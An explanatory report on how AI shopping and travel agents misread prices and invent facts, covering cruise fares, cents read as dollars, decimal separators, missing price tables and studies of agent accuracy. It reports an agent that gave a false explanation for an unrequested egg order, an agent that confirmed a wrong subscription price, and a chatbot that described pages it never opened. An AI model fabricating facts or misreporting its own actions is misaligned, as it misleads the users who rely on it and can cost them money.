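# How AI assistants misread prices and invent facts in online transactions

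## The reported cases and the path from web page to purchase

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini read web pages for their users. They look up prices, compare offers and, in a growing number of services, place the order and pay for it. Each is built on a language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict what text comes next, then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. A language model by itself only produces text. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a browser or a payment service, that takes several steps towards a goal a person has set. It opens a page, uses the result to choose its next action, and continues until it finishes the task or gives up.

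AI assistants' mistakes in online transactions range from prices with extra zeros to invented medical warnings and school places. The public evidence is patchy, consisting of anecdotes, a few surveys and tests, and many warnings about what might go wrong.

### River cruises at £200,000

In January 2026 Janus Boye, whose firm runs conferences and member calls for people who manage large websites, wrote up a call with the consultant Tom Cranstoun. The write-up describes an AI agent that was researching river cruises and returned prices above £200,000 per person. The real prices were about £2,000 to £4,000, so the agent's figures were at least fifty times too high.

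Boye attributes the error to European number formatting and missing safeguards. Countries mark decimals and thousands differently (Britain writes 2,030.00 where Germany writes 2.030,00), and a program that applies the wrong convention can make a price a hundred times larger. The agent had no range check, a rule that flags values outside expected limits, and it did not compare the price with similar offers. It also had no structured data, the labelled fields in which a page can state its price and currency for machines. It presented the £200,000 as confidently as it would a verified price.

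This is weak evidence. Boye was repeating what came up in a call, and he doesn't identify the agent, the cruise site or the date of the search. Without the page or the agent's output, nobody else can check the diagnosis, and other faults could produce the same error. For example, a price stored in pence but read as pounds would also come out a hundred times too high. Cranstoun also has a stake in the story. According to CMS Critic, a trade site, he wrote *MX: The Handbook* and founded a group that writes standards for "machine experience", his term for designing content so that machines can read it. He also belongs to an expert group at Boye's firm, and in *The Invisible Users*, Boye warmly recommended an earlier version of the book. The story is still believable, because confusion over decimal marks is an old and common software fault. But it is a single anecdote about researching a cruise,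 and Boye doesn't mention a booking or payment.

Cranstoun's other accounts add nothing about the cruise. CMS Critic's *MX to the MAX*, a write-up of a podcast interview about the handbook, doesn't mention it. He tells a second travel story, this time first-hand, in Boye & Company's *The AI Isn't the Problem. The Web Is*. He asked an unnamed assistant to get him from Rovinj in Croatia to Malaga on 16 June. Each leg of the route it gave him sounded plausible, but the journey was impossible. The ferry did not run on that date, the bus went to one airport while the flight left from another, and the connection times overlapped.

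He blames the web more than the model, because websites often present timetables and seasonal limits in a form that software cannot reliably interpret. That seems only partly right. His examples of what a person understands but a machine may not include the phrase "seasonal service from 20 June", which is already plain text. If a system reads that phrase and still proposes the ferry for 16 June, it has failed to apply a fact it had, and better labelling would only partly help.

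### Facts with nothing behind them

The £200,000 cruise is an example of a misreading. According to Cranstoun, a real page showed the correct price, but the agent took a wrong value from it. In a fabrication, the assistant states a specific fact that none of its sources support. The usual word for fabrication is hallucination, but people use it loosely. The *AI Airlock Hallucination Simulation Report* from the MHRA, Britain's medicines regulator, uses it for factual inaccuracies, fabricated content and nonsensical output.

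People often worry that AI assistants will invent drug interactions or school catchments. A drug interaction is a change in one medicine's effect caused by taking another with it, and a false warning could lead someone to drop a treatment or order a different product. A school catchment is the area whose residents get priority, or a guaranteed place, at a given school, and a family might sign a lease because of an invented one. Neither example appears in Boye's account of the call or in the two later pieces on Cranstoun's work, and the only catchments Cranstoun mentions in them are those of airports.

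The evidence on drug interactions is indirect. iatroX, a company that sells AI tools to clinicians, lists made-up interactions among the typical errors of medical chatbots, but a vendor's blog is weak evidence. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* (2026), released in April, announced a BMJ Open audit that put 50 medical questions to several chatbots. Fox's *New study* (2026) reports that 58% of Grok's answers were problematic, compared with 52% of ChatGPT's and 50% of Meta AI's. Those figures cover medical answers in general, including incomplete ones, so they are little help in estimating how often a chatbot invents an interaction.

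In at least one documented case, an Australian estate agency published a rental listing, written with ChatGPT, that named nearby schools that do not exist, according to the OECD's *LJ Hooker Apologizes for AI-Generated Real Estate Listing Error* (2024). No AI agent was buying or renting anything in that case. For school catchments, there are mainly warnings. In ActiveRain's *What You Should Never Let AI Write in a Real Estate Listing*, for example, property practitioners list wrong or outdated school districts among the details that AI tools make up. There is no known case of an AI agent completing a transaction based on an invented catchment boundary.

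More mundane fabrications have also led to purchases. *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) reports that an AI agent filling a grocery basket for an investor named Matt Smith added four cartons of 18 eggs, though eggs weren't on his shopping list. Smith checked out, and 72 eggs arrived at his house. The evidence is Smith's own screenshots of a conversation with the agent, posted in November 2026, so it is first-hand but unconfirmed. Invented travel tips also seem to be common. KVIA's *Survey* (2026) reports a poll by Greetwell, a travel concierge company, in which one in six travellers who used AI said it had recommended a place, tour or activity that wasn't real. Greetwell sells human advice and so benefits from this finding, and travellers' recollections are imprecise.

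Besides misreadings and fabrications, there are relayed errors, in which the assistant correctly repeats a source that is wrong or out of date. For example, a company might misprint a subscription price in an email, and an assistant might read the email and pass the number on unchanged. Salesforce's *Understand Why an Agent Can Be Confidently Wrong*, a training unit for people who run such systems, has learners practise the same distinction, between hallucinations and wrong answers that come from unreliable data, before they choose a remedy. That order makes sense because the remedies differ. A better number parser would not fix the misprinted price, which has to be corrected in the email, a remedy that would not help with Smith's eggs.

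### From page to purchase

Suppose a traveller asks an agent to book a week's river cruise for two, at no more than £3,000 each. The agent has to fetch the cruise pages, turn them into text, extract the values it needs, convert them into a common form, compare the offers, choose one, pay, and report back. Real systems merge or repeat some of these steps, but the order is useful for finding where an error began.

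Agents that **fetch** the same web page do not all receive the same content. Cranstoun's *Without Cogs, No Machine Moves* explains that a small model running on a phone may get only the HTML code that the server first sends, while an agent with browsing tools gets the page after its scripts have run. A price that a script loads late can therefore be present for one agent and missing for another. Relayed errors can also begin at this stage, because the page may already be wrong. While checking his Croatian itinerary, Cranstoun opened a booking page that still looked live, although the ferry operator had gone bust. He argues that the empty calendar would make a person suspicious, but an agent might report that there was a ferry. He found the page himself and does not show that it misled any assistant.

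**Turning the page into text.** Most agents then convert the page to text for the model, though some work from screenshots. The conversion can lose meaning carried by the layout. If a cruise line strikes out last year's fare and prints the new one beside it, the text may contain both prices without showing which is current. Both numbers are still correct, but the model could mistake the old fare for the new one.

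**Extracting values.** The model now picks out the fare, the sailing date, the cabin type and the cancellation terms. It may misread the page by choosing the wrong figure, such as the deposit instead of the full fare. If the page gives no fare, the model may fabricate a plausible one. Cranstoun writes of every machine reading a page, "It finds a declaration, or it guesses," but a model can also tell the user that the fare is missing. Developers try to encourage this through grounding, which ties each of the model's statements to a source it has retrieved. According to Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026), grounding had made answers more accurate by May 2026 without making them fully reliable.

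**Converting.** Before the agent can compare the fares, it has to convert euros into pounds, cabin prices into prices per person, and strings such as "2.030,00" into numbers. If Cranstoun's diagnosis is right, the cruise error happened during this step or during extraction, just before it. The page was correct, and the copied text may have been too, but the resulting number was wrong.

**Comparing.** At this stage, a wrong value starts to affect the other offers. A cruise that seems to cost £200,000 drops to the bottom of the list, and the traveller may never hear of it. The cruise line loses a customer and the traveller perhaps misses a good offer, but nobody pays £200,000. The opposite error would be worse for the buyer, since a £2,000 cruise that appears to cost £20 goes to the top. Comparing also means combining facts from separate pages. The Rovinj itinerary failed at this step because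 the connection between the bus and the flight was not real, though the bus and the flight could each have been.

**Deciding.** The agent compares the remaining offers with what the person wants, which the person may not have fully explained. In November, *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) described a test of this by the payments company Visa. Visa sent 22 agents on 15 shopping trips each, for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Another AI agent played the shopper and disclosed only part of its list of needs. For the television, the needs included a 30-day return window and compatibility with a child's games console. The agents succeeded about 57% of the time. The two best, one on Google's Gemini and one on Meta's Muse, reached 82%. An agent on Anthropic's Claude reached 76%, and the best-placed OpenAI agent that Roberts mentions reached 64%. More expensive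 models did somewhat better, with the five most expensive averaging 67% and the five cheapest 50%.

Visa's study mostly measures whether an agent asks the right questions before it buys. An agent failed the test if it bought the wrong product or never suggested a suitable one, and it could do either after reading every price on the page correctly, so the remaining 43% is not a rate of misread prices.

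**Paying.** This is the first stage at which a mistake can cost the buyer money rather than just waste time. Kaffes points out in *Imagine Everything That Could Go Wrong*, a short piece for Columbia University's engineering school, that an agent can't necessarily undo a card transaction, and that hours or days may pass before anyone notices a mistake. The seller's checkout normally calculates the amount due, so a misread price usually affects which product the agent buys, not how much the buyer is charged for it. An agent can also make the wrong purchase even if it reads the price correctly. In a hypothetical example from the law firm Morgan Lewis's *AI Concierge Services* (2026), a traveller flying to Rome asks for a hotel in Naples, and the agent books a nonrefundable room in Naples, Florida.

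Agents that can take this step are already on the market. In September, *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* (Dent, 2026) reported on one that books trips, concert tickets and restaurants. But in November, *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents* (Stoltz, 2026) reported that United Airlines had banned AI agents from booking flights for its customers.

**Reporting back.** Finally, the agent tells the user what it did, and this account can be wrong even when the purchase was right. Many sites confirm an order with a small message that appears for only a few seconds. Boye notes that an agent may miss this message and treat a successful action as a failed one. An agent can also give a false explanation for a mistake, as it did with Smith's egg order. When Smith asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had no good answer, then suggested that it had misread the line for eggs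 in a photo of his list. Smith replied that there was no such line, and the agent wrote that it had added the eggs "without any reason". A user without the list to hand might well have believed the agent's earlier suggestion, which described a fabrication as a misreading.

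## How a web page reaches the model

An agent can receive the same web page in several forms, depending on the tools its developer has given it, and every form leaves something out. A price can be missing from what the model receives, or it can arrive without the details that show which product it belongs to.

### What each form leaves out

The fullest form is usually the raw HTML, which holds the page's text along with menus, styling instructions and tracking scripts. In *When AI Reads the Web Wrong*, Hurley measured 50 websites and found that the average page had about 33,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. Only about a quarter of those were content. He argues that the clutter makes a model more likely to pick the wrong number when it looks for a specific one. That is plausible, but his company, Plasmate Labs, is developing a rival page format, so he benefits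 from the argument.

Many agents get a stripped version of the page instead. A program deletes the code and keeps the words, often as markdown, a simple notation for headings and lists. This shrank Hurley's average page to about 4,500 tokens. Stripping also removes the boundaries between the main text, the sidebar and the adverts, so a price in a promotional box looks like any other price.

Browsers also build an accessibility tree, an outline of the page's headings, links, buttons and text. It is mainly for screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind people, but it also suits web agents because it names the things they can click. The tree keeps the order and function of the elements but drops most of their appearance. A model working from it gets no sign that one price is large and bold while another is small and grey.

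A screenshot keeps the page's appearance but covers only what is on display at that moment, so it misses a price further down the page or behind a closed tab. The model also has to recognise digits and decimal marks in an image. In *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025) gave their browsing agent only the accessibility tree, because adding screenshots had lowered scores in earlier tests on the same simulated shops.

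An agent can also bypass the page. Some shops publish a data feed, a file that lists their products and prices. Others accept tool calls, which are direct requests to the shop's software, and return labelled fields. The agent then doesn't have to process menus or adverts, but it misses anything the shop has no field for, such as a footnote explaining that a cruise fare excludes port taxes.

### Price tables that never arrive

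The server sends a page with an empty space for the price table, and the visitor's browser then runs JavaScript that fetches the prices and draws the table. A person notices a short delay at most. If the script doesn't run, the model gets a heading, some marketing copy and no prices. It may not get an error message either, because the page downloaded successfully.

On the home page of Siteline, a company that sells software for tracking AI agents' visits to websites, a program that doesn't run JavaScript gets the words "Interactive chart available when JavaScript is enabled" instead of a chart. An agent can work out from this message that something is missing, but an empty price table may give no such clue.

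Growth Unhinged, a newsletter for software companies, checked 77 public pricing pages and found that bots could read 57 of them in full. Ten pages hid at least 40% of their body content. The causes included JavaScript tables, prices that appear only after a click on a tab or calculator, price widgets loaded from a separate site, and rules that block bots.

Siteline's founder, David Kaufman, tested what an agent does when it can't read a price. The test, published in June 2026, covered 100 business software products, 20 in each of five categories, according to the marketing trade site PPC Land. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the monthly price and list the main features of every public plan. Kaufman ran 534 sessions.

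The agent took 17 seconds to search for the pricing page of Linear, a project management tool, fetch it and read all four plans. The pricing page of Zendesk, which sells customer support software, loaded without its price table because the table needed JavaScript. The agent tried a page comparing the plans, failed again, and took its information from two blog posts on other companies' sites. That session lasted 53 seconds and cost nearly five times as much as the Linear one.

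In 30% of sessions the agent hit at least one access error, such as a blocked or broken page. Those sessions drew 58% of their content from third parties, compared with 12% in sessions without an error. In 5% of sessions the agent used nothing from the vendor's own site. A price table that was invisible to the agent did not count as an access error, so the 30% figure excludes sessions where that was the only problem. The Zendesk sessions had no recorded access errors, yet 60% of their content came from third parties.

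The test measured where the agent got its information, not whether the final prices were right, so it gives no error rate for prices. A price taken from a blog post may well be correct. Search Engine Journal's *AI Agents Are Failing To Read B2B Pricing, Study Warns* points out that Siteline also sells a tool for checking whether a site is ready for agents, so the company has an interest in finding that many sites aren't. The test also covered only one model doing one task. Some of the reliance on outside sources had little to do with page formats, since 14% of the products had no public price for any plan.

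A July follow-up, *Where AI agents get stuck on your site* (Indig, 2026), reported milder results. Indig and Kaufman gave an agent three research tasks for each of 100 products and ran each task five times. The agent answered the pricing question from the vendor's own site in 79% of runs. Access errors affected only 7% of runs, but that figure isn't directly comparable with the 30% in June because it includes questions about security and integrations, which caused less trouble.

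The agent cited at least one outside source in 18% of pricing runs even when the vendor published a price, and in 45% when it did not. In the other 55% of runs without a published price, the agent used only the vendor's pages and usually reported that the company published no price or wanted buyers to contact its sales team. That answer is much better than an old price from a blog, and it required no change to the website.

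An agent can also invent the contents of a page it fails to open. The Pricer reports that the free version of ChatGPT tried to open three links, got a server error each time, and then described "probable" products from a page it had never read. This is weak evidence, because the site is little known and tested only three links.

### The wrong price on the right page

An agent can misread a price even when the page loads correctly, because product pages rarely contain only one price. They often show a row of alternatives below or beside the main product, each with its own price. Kim, Heo and colleagues (2026) found in *AgenticShop* that some web agents mistook the price of a nearby alternative for that of the main product.

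Kim and colleagues gave eight systems 350 shopping tasks on the open web. Four were chatbots or models with a search tool, including ChatGPT Search and Claude Sonnet 4, and four were agents that browse sites themselves, such as Browser Use. All date from 2025 or earlier. To check the answers, the researchers loaded each product page in full and took screenshots, because some content might not appear in the page as first sent. They found the mistaken prices when they went through the systems' logs and answers by hand. They give an example of the error but don't report how often it occurred.

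Kim and colleagues also found that about 70% of the systems' failures on price came from recommending products over the shopper's budget. Some of those may have been misreadings, but the researchers suggest two other causes. Prices on the live web change often and differ between versions of a product, and the full cost may be scattered across a base price, shipping, taxes and discounts. An agent could read every number correctly and still add them up wrongly or leave one out, so the 70% figure is not a misreading rate.

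Mistakenly giving the price of a neighbouring product is also harder to spot than a £200,000 cruise, because shops tend to put similar items next to each other and the wrong price is usually believable. Searching the page for the number wouldn't expose the error, because the number is there. Hurley makes this point about checking an agent's claims against plain text, and it is one of his better arguments for recording which part of the page a price came from.

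### Accurate copies of wrong information

In *How we're preventing AI misinformation at DBT*, Di Tunno and Starr (2026), who work on web content at Britain's Department for Business and Trade, describe a Google search for the cost of setting up a charity in the UK. Google's AI overview, a machine-written summary, gave the fee as £40 by post or £13 online. The fee for incorporating a company had been £124 by post or £100 online since 1 February 2026.

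GOV.UK, the government's website, had an up-to-date main page on registering a company. But the search mentioned a charity, and the AI system used an old, unmaintained page on the same site that also mentioned one. This was a relayed error, though the system also chose its source badly, since the main page was correct. Di Tunno and Starr say that almost nobody used to find such pages, but that AI systems now retrieve them to answer narrow questions.

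To remove the sources, the department looked for guidance pages that had no current owner, no update in five years and fewer than 11 views in that time, and it found 150. It redirected them rather than adding warning banners, because people in its user research had skipped over such banners and it wanted to be sure that AI systems would not pick the pages up. This is a small start, since GOV.UK had about 700,000 pages in early 2024. Old figures also remain in press releases. Di Tunno adds in the comments that AI systems have used those figures even after the department updated its main guidance, although every release is dated.

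*Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer* (Mitchell, 2026) describes how Who Gives A Crap, an Australian company that sells toilet paper by subscription, emailed a customer the wrong price in July 2026. The company was raising its prices by what its co-founder called "a few dollars", but a typo in the email listed the change as from $66 for 48 rolls to $69.50 for 24. The company meant $69.50 for 48 rolls. When the customer wrote back to question the increase, the company's AI agent confirmed it.

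CXM's *Toilet Paper, a Typo, and a Customer Service AI Agent* calculates that the mistyped price would have raised the cost of a roll from $1.38 to $2.90. The correct price raised it to about $1.45. The agent apologised for "unclear messaging" while repeating the wrong figure. The company later sent the customer a correction and shut the agent down.

It isn't clear whether the agent read the mistyped email and repeated the company's error, or agreed with the customer's account of the email without checking any source. Either way, the company's current price list would presumably have settled the question, and the customer had given the agent good reason to check it.

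Old prices may also explain some results from Toolradar (2026), a software directory with a commercial interest in the subject. On September 1 it asked GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash for the cheapest paid plan of each of 70 software tools. The models gave the correct current price in 43 of 210 answers and mostly declined to name one in the rest. Of the prices they named, 42% were wrong, typically because the plan was out of date. For ChatGPT, Claude gave $20, the price of the Plus plan, although an $8 plan called Go was now the cheapest. Claude could have taken that price from an outdated web page or from its training data, and the answer alone isn't enough to tell which.

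### Prices with labels

Structured data spares an agent from guessing which number on a page is the price. The most common vocabulary for it is schema.org, in which a Product is the thing for sale and an Offer sets out the terms. Leaving out the line that identifies the vocabulary, the label for a £2,030 cruise could look like this:

```json
{
  "@type": "Product",
  "name": "Seven-night river cruise",
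  "offers": {
    "@type": "Offer",
    "price": "2030.00",
    "priceCurrency": "GBP"
  }
}
```

Browsers don't display this code to shoppers. It ties the amount to a named product and puts the currency in its own field. Schema.org also asks publishers to use a full stop as the decimal mark and no thousands separator, so a German shop and a British one should write the number the same way. An agent that read the amount from this code would avoid the confusion over number formats that Boye blames for the £200,000 cruise.

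Indig recommends such labels to software companies and says they raised one page's score from 73 to 93 out of 100 on a test of readiness for agents. But later in the article, he attributes what appears to be the same jump entirely to a change in how the testing tool fetched the page. The score is also weak evidence for labels because it measures how easily an agent can read a page, not whether the agent gets the price right.

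Steiner and colleagues built four simulated shops with 4,421 offers for computer parts and other electronics, and set 91 tasks, such as finding a particular product, comparing prices and checking out. They ran the tasks with four models from 2025 (GPT-4.1, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4) and gave each model four ways of reaching the shops.

The first was ordinary browsing of HTML pages. The second was retrieval, where the agent searched an index of stripped text from all four shops. The third was the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for models to call outside tools. Each shop used its own names for the fields it returned through MCP. The last was NLWeb, which accepts questions in ordinary language and returns schema.org fields. The table gives averages across the four models. A search task counted as complete only if the agent returned exactly the right set of product links.

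| Interface | What the agent received | All tasks completed | Cheapest-product tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTML | Accessibility tree of each page | 57% | 58% |
| Retrieval | Stripped text from a search index | 68% | 63% |
| MCP | Each shop's own labelled fields | 62% | 57% |
| NLWeb | Schema.org fields | 64% | 51% |

Both interfaces with labelled fields beat browsing overall and took about a minute per task, compared with nearly five minutes for browsing. But retrieval, which used plain text, did best. When the task was to find the cheapest suitable product, NLWeb came last despite its standard price fields, and GPT-5 browsing ordinary pages had the highest completion rate, 75%. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of labels, because the interfaces also differed in how the agent searched. For instance, the retrieval agent could search all four shops at once.

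Steiner and colleagues also examined the mistakes that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 made with the three interfaces other than HTML. Price errors were the most common kind in tasks that asked for the cheapest product. With MCP and NLWeb, the agents often chose an offer slightly more expensive than the best one, either because they had failed to retrieve all the relevant offers or because they had retrieved the right one but picked another. In other tasks, they treated phrases such as "more than" and "less than" as "equal to". Clean price fields can't prevent mistakes like these, which arise when the agent searches for and compares offers.

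### How far the web is to blame

Cranstoun puts most of the blame for agents' errors on websites, and Hurley extends this argument to Air Canada. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to partly refund a passenger, Jake Moffatt, after its chatbot wrongly told him that he could book a full-fare flight and apply for a bereavement discount afterwards. Hurley believes that the chatbot misread a correct policy because of the clutter around it on the page, but this is conjecture, since he has no record of what the chatbot read.

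The missing price tables are stronger evidence for his side, since a model can't read a price it never receives. But the website is only part of the explanation. Zendesk's table needs JavaScript, which an agent that drives a full browser normally runs. PPC Land reports Siteline's claim that agents from Anthropic and OpenAI don't run JavaScript, but that can only apply to their simpler fetching tools. Developers choose these tools, presumably to save time and money, and could have the agent open a browser when a pricing page arrives without prices.

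The choice of model matters too. On the cheapest-product tasks in the simulated shops, agents using NLWeb completed 27% with GPT-4.1 and 65% with GPT-5, though the shops and their labels were the same. That 38-point gap is about three times the difference between the best and worst interfaces' averages on those tasks.

Labels can also be wrong. A shop whose software stores prices in pence might publish 203000 for a cruise that costs £2,030. A label can become outdated if the shop updates the visible price but not the hidden one, and customers are unlikely to report a mismatch they can't see. A dishonest seller could declare a price of £20 to reach the top of an agent's list, then charge the full fare at checkout. Steiner and colleagues did not test for any of these problems, so it is unclear how often they happen. The possibility is still a good reason to compare the prices on the page, in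 the feed and at checkout before paying.

Better formatting would not have corrected the charity fees or the toilet paper price. Assistants can also get prices wrong without using the open web. University of Sydney's *Woolworths AI agent rambled about its mother* (2026) reports that tests of Olive, the Australian supermarket's own shopping assistant, revealed pricing errors for basic items. The cause isn't known, but Woolworths runs both the assistant and the shop, so the errors are hard to attribute to another company's website.

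## How a price gains or loses zeros

An agent can receive a complete, correct price and still misread it as a hundred times higher. An error by a factor of ten or more is called an order-of-magnitude error. The best-documented ones in shopping happen when software mistakes a decimal mark for a thousands separator or reads an amount in cents as dollars. Both mistakes multiply or divide the price by a power of ten, so the size of the error is a clue to its cause.

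### Full stops and commas

To calculate with a German price such as "2.030,00", a program must first convert the text to the number 2030. It can easily go wrong by deleting both separators, which gives 203000, a hundred times too high. It can also apply British rules and drop the comma as a thousands separator, which gives 2.03, a thousand times too low.

The result also depends on how the site writes its prices. All four prices in this table follow German conventions.

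| Text on the page | Correct value | Separators deleted | Read by British rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.030,00 | 2,030 | 203,000 | 2.03 |
| 2030,00 | 2,030 | 203,000 | 203,000 |
| 2.030 | 2,030 | 2,030 | 2.03 |
| 20,50 | 20.50 | 2,050 | 2,050 |

Deleting the separators from a price multiplies it by ten for each decimal digit, so it does not change a price without decimals. A developer who tests the program only on whole-euro prices would never see the fault.

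The pricing error in Boye's account of a river cruise is consistent with multiplying the real fares by a hundred, which would turn them into £200,000 to £400,000. This could happen by deleting the separators or by reading a fare written as "2030,00" under British rules, which treat the comma as a thousands separator. But this is a reconstruction, because Boye did not publish the text of the page.

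A program with a rule that a comma can also mark decimals can still misread prices. *Notations Around the World* (2010), a survey of mathematical notation, points out that such rules tend to fail because whichever character isn't the decimal mark often separates thousands. The program can read "12,5" as twelve and a half, but "12,500" could be twelve and a half or twelve thousand five hundred.

Ordinary code can make these mistakes after a language model has written the number correctly. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a program that scored a model's answers to maths problems in Greek, which uses the same separators as German. The program deleted commas and read the rest as an English decimal. When the model answered 114.200, which is 114,200 in English notation, the program read 114.2 and marked it wrong. It did this to five of the six answers written in that style,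 all of them correct. It would also have turned 3,5 into 35.

The fault affected only 5 of 1,100 answers, and the researchers noticed it while checking the code for another purpose. Tests in English would not have exposed it. An agent that passes prices through similar code could misreport them the same way, however good its model is.

### A comma that disappeared from a file

A separator can also disappear before the model sees the number. In *Assistants API File Upload does not read comma places in financial documents*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer reports that an assistant read 690,00 as 69000 in an uploaded German financial document, and that the same error occurred with several documents.

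Another user blamed the model and suggested telling it which number format the documents used. The developer tried this without success, then looked at the footnote where the assistant quoted its source. The footnote also gave 69000, although the document contained the comma. A later post reports the same problem with 450,00, which became 45000.

The footnote suggests that OpenAI's software lost the comma while extracting text from the file. That would explain why the instruction didn't help, since the model would never have received the comma. The footnote isn't proof, because the model could have altered the quotation, and the posts don't identify which model was running.

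Tests of extraction software can miss such changes too. In *ParseBench-2*, Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a test of 4,317 document pages for LlamaIndex, which sells such software. They checked their scoring method by planting errors in correct tables, such as a decimal point that turned 35 into 3.5. An early version scored this change as a difference in wording and gave too small a penalty in 44% of 45 tables. After they revised the method, that share fell to 2%.

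The best extraction program scored 90.1 out of 100 on the finished test, and the best model working directly from the page image scored 85.7. Both scores also cover formatting, charts and forms, so they don't measure how often numbers were misread.

### Cents read as dollars

Many payment systems store prices in minor units, the smallest unit of a currency, because whole numbers avoid rounding errors. A price of $6.00 becomes 600. This works well as long as every program that reads the number treats it as minor units.

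In *MCP tool behavior issue*, a 2026 thread on the developer forum of Shopify, which provides software for online shops, a developer with the username Sneha_Avuthu reported tests of an assistant connected to Shopify's catalogue tool. For a $6.00 T-shirt, the tool returned the price in cents, as 600, with the currency USD, and the model told the user that the shirt cost $600. The model also gave the price of a $25.00 baby bath seat as $2,500.

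Shopify replied that the catalogue search was working as specified, and that 600 USD represented $6.00. It also asked for a sample of the data from a second tool, to check whether the developer was using an older version. Nobody in the thread names the model. The wrong prices came up in the developer's own tests, so the thread is not evidence that a customer paid too much or abandoned a purchase.

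Shopify was right about the format. Its tool follows the Universal Commerce Protocol, a shared standard for shopping agents, which sets amounts in "Minor units (cents)". But the model's mistake is easy to understand from the sample data in Shopify's *Storefront Catalog MCP*, the tool's documentation. This is the price of a bag of coffee:

```json
"price": {"amount": 1899, "currency": "USD"}
```

The documentation mentions minor units, but the data does not. A model given only the data has to guess whether the coffee costs $18.99 or $1,899. Common sense is enough for coffee, but a watch with the amount 12000 could plausibly cost $120 or $12,000.

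tianpan.co's *Your Tool Schema Validates Types, Not Units* (2026), a post on an engineering blog, offers an explanation. A model has seen prices in dollars far more often than prices in cents, and a single line of instructions may not overcome that habit. Software that checks whether the amount is a number won't notice, because 600 is a valid number in either unit. The post recommends putting the unit in the name of the field, so that "amount" might become "amount_cents". It gives no measurements, but the change is cheap and would have removed the ambiguity in Shopify's data.

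To convert an amount in minor units, a program uses this formula:

price = amount / 10^d

The variable d is the number of decimal places the currency uses. It is 2 for US dollars, 3 for Kuwaiti dinars, and 0 for Japanese yen, which have no smaller unit in use. The table shows what an amount of 12000 means in each currency, and what happens if an agent skips the division or always divides by 100.

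| Currency | d | Correct price | No division | Always divided by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US dollar | 2 | 120 | 12,000 (100 times too high) | 120 (correct) |
| Japanese yen | 0 | 12,000 | 12,000 (correct) | 120 (100 times too low) |
| Kuwaiti dinar | 3 | 12 | 12,000 (1,000 times too high) | 120 (10 times too high) |

A developer who fixed the $600 shirt by dividing every amount by 100 would therefore create a new error for shops in Japan.

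The international standard ISO 4217 (ISO, 2015) gives the number of decimals for each currency, but payment companies don't always follow it. The payment company Adyen departs from the standard by giving the Chilean peso two decimals (*Currency codes*), while its competitor Stripe gives it none (*Supported currencies*). A charge of 10,000 pesos is thus 1000000 in Adyen's system and 10000 in Stripe's.

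Stripe's page lists the Ugandan shilling among the currencies that need no multiplication, but explains further down that users must enter a charge of 5 shillings as 500. Anyone who stopped reading at the list would enter an amount a hundred times too small.

OpenAI's price format varies between stages of a purchase. Shops that send it their catalogues must write prices in major units, such as dollars with decimals for the cents. OpenAI's *Product feed schema* warns that "79.99 USD" means 79 dollars and 99 cents, not 7,999 dollars. But for orders placed inside ChatGPT, the examples in OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec* mostly use whole numbers.

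In the specification's first example, an item costs 300, the tax is 30 and the total is 330, but the list of totals gives the tax as "0.30". If the whole numbers are cents, 30 and "0.30" both mean 30 cents, but a program that adds 300 and 0.30 gets 300.30 instead of 330. This is an error in an example, not a reported overcharge, but developers tend to build from examples, so it could end up in real software.

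An agent can make the same mistake when it searches for products. Universal Commerce Protocol's *Catalog Search Capability* takes price limits in minor units too, so an agent looking for a cruise under £3,000 has to send 300000. If it sends 3000, it will search for cruises under £30, find nothing, and perhaps tell the traveller that no cruise fits the budget. This error is harder to notice than a $600 T-shirt because the traveller never sees a strange price.

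In *Search_shop_catalog tool vanished without notice!*, another thread on Shopify's forum, a developer reports that a price limit of 2000 seemed to mean £20.00 in a shop that used pounds. The limit appeared to stop working when the request also named a currency, though the developer had not tested this properly. The standard lets a shop ignore a price limit if the request doesn't name a currency or the shop can't convert it, so an agent can't assume that every product it gets back is within the limit.

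### How the model handles digits

If the text arrives intact, an agent may leave the conversion to the language model. The model receives a number as tokens rather than as a single quantity, and model families split numbers differently. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models and early Llama models use one token per digit. Newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models have tokens for groups of up to three digits.

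A model that groups digits from the left splits 2030 into 203 and 0, and 203000 into 203 and 000. The two prices then start with the same token and differ only in the last one. A model could conceivably add or drop zeros for this reason, but that is speculation. The research the paper cites is about arithmetic, where grouping digits from the left lowered accuracy and splitting numbers into single digits worked better.

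Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) ran the most relevant test of number formats in *1,729 vs. १७२९*. They wrote 336 arithmetic problems in six formats and gave them to nine models, all from 2025 or earlier, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the models had to answer in the same format as the question, they did best with the British and American style (922,436.38) and worst with the German style (922.436,38). In the researchers' statistical analysis, the odds of a correct answer in German style were about a tenth of those in British style.

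Training text probably explains part of the gap. In samples from four public collections of such text, the British style accounted for 63% of formatted numbers and the German style for under 7%. Many strings with full stops between groups of digits were IP addresses, which identify computers on a network, rather than quantities.

Much of the difficulty, however, lay in writing the answer in the required style, so the result doesn't mean that models are ten times worse at reading German prices. When Reddy and colleagues accepted answers in any format, all the large models except Gemini 2.5 Pro handled formatted numbers about as well as plain ones. An agent that only has to copy a price also has an easier job than one that has to multiply it.

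The researchers suggest that Gemini did poorly partly because it splits numbers into one token per digit. That can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3 4B also uses one token per digit and was the most accurate of the small models they examined, with accuracy close to that of the large ones.

Telling the models which separators the problem used made almost no difference, but showing them two worked examples raised accuracy by 20–60%. A developer who relies on a model to convert prices should therefore include a few prices with their correct values, not just a description of the format.

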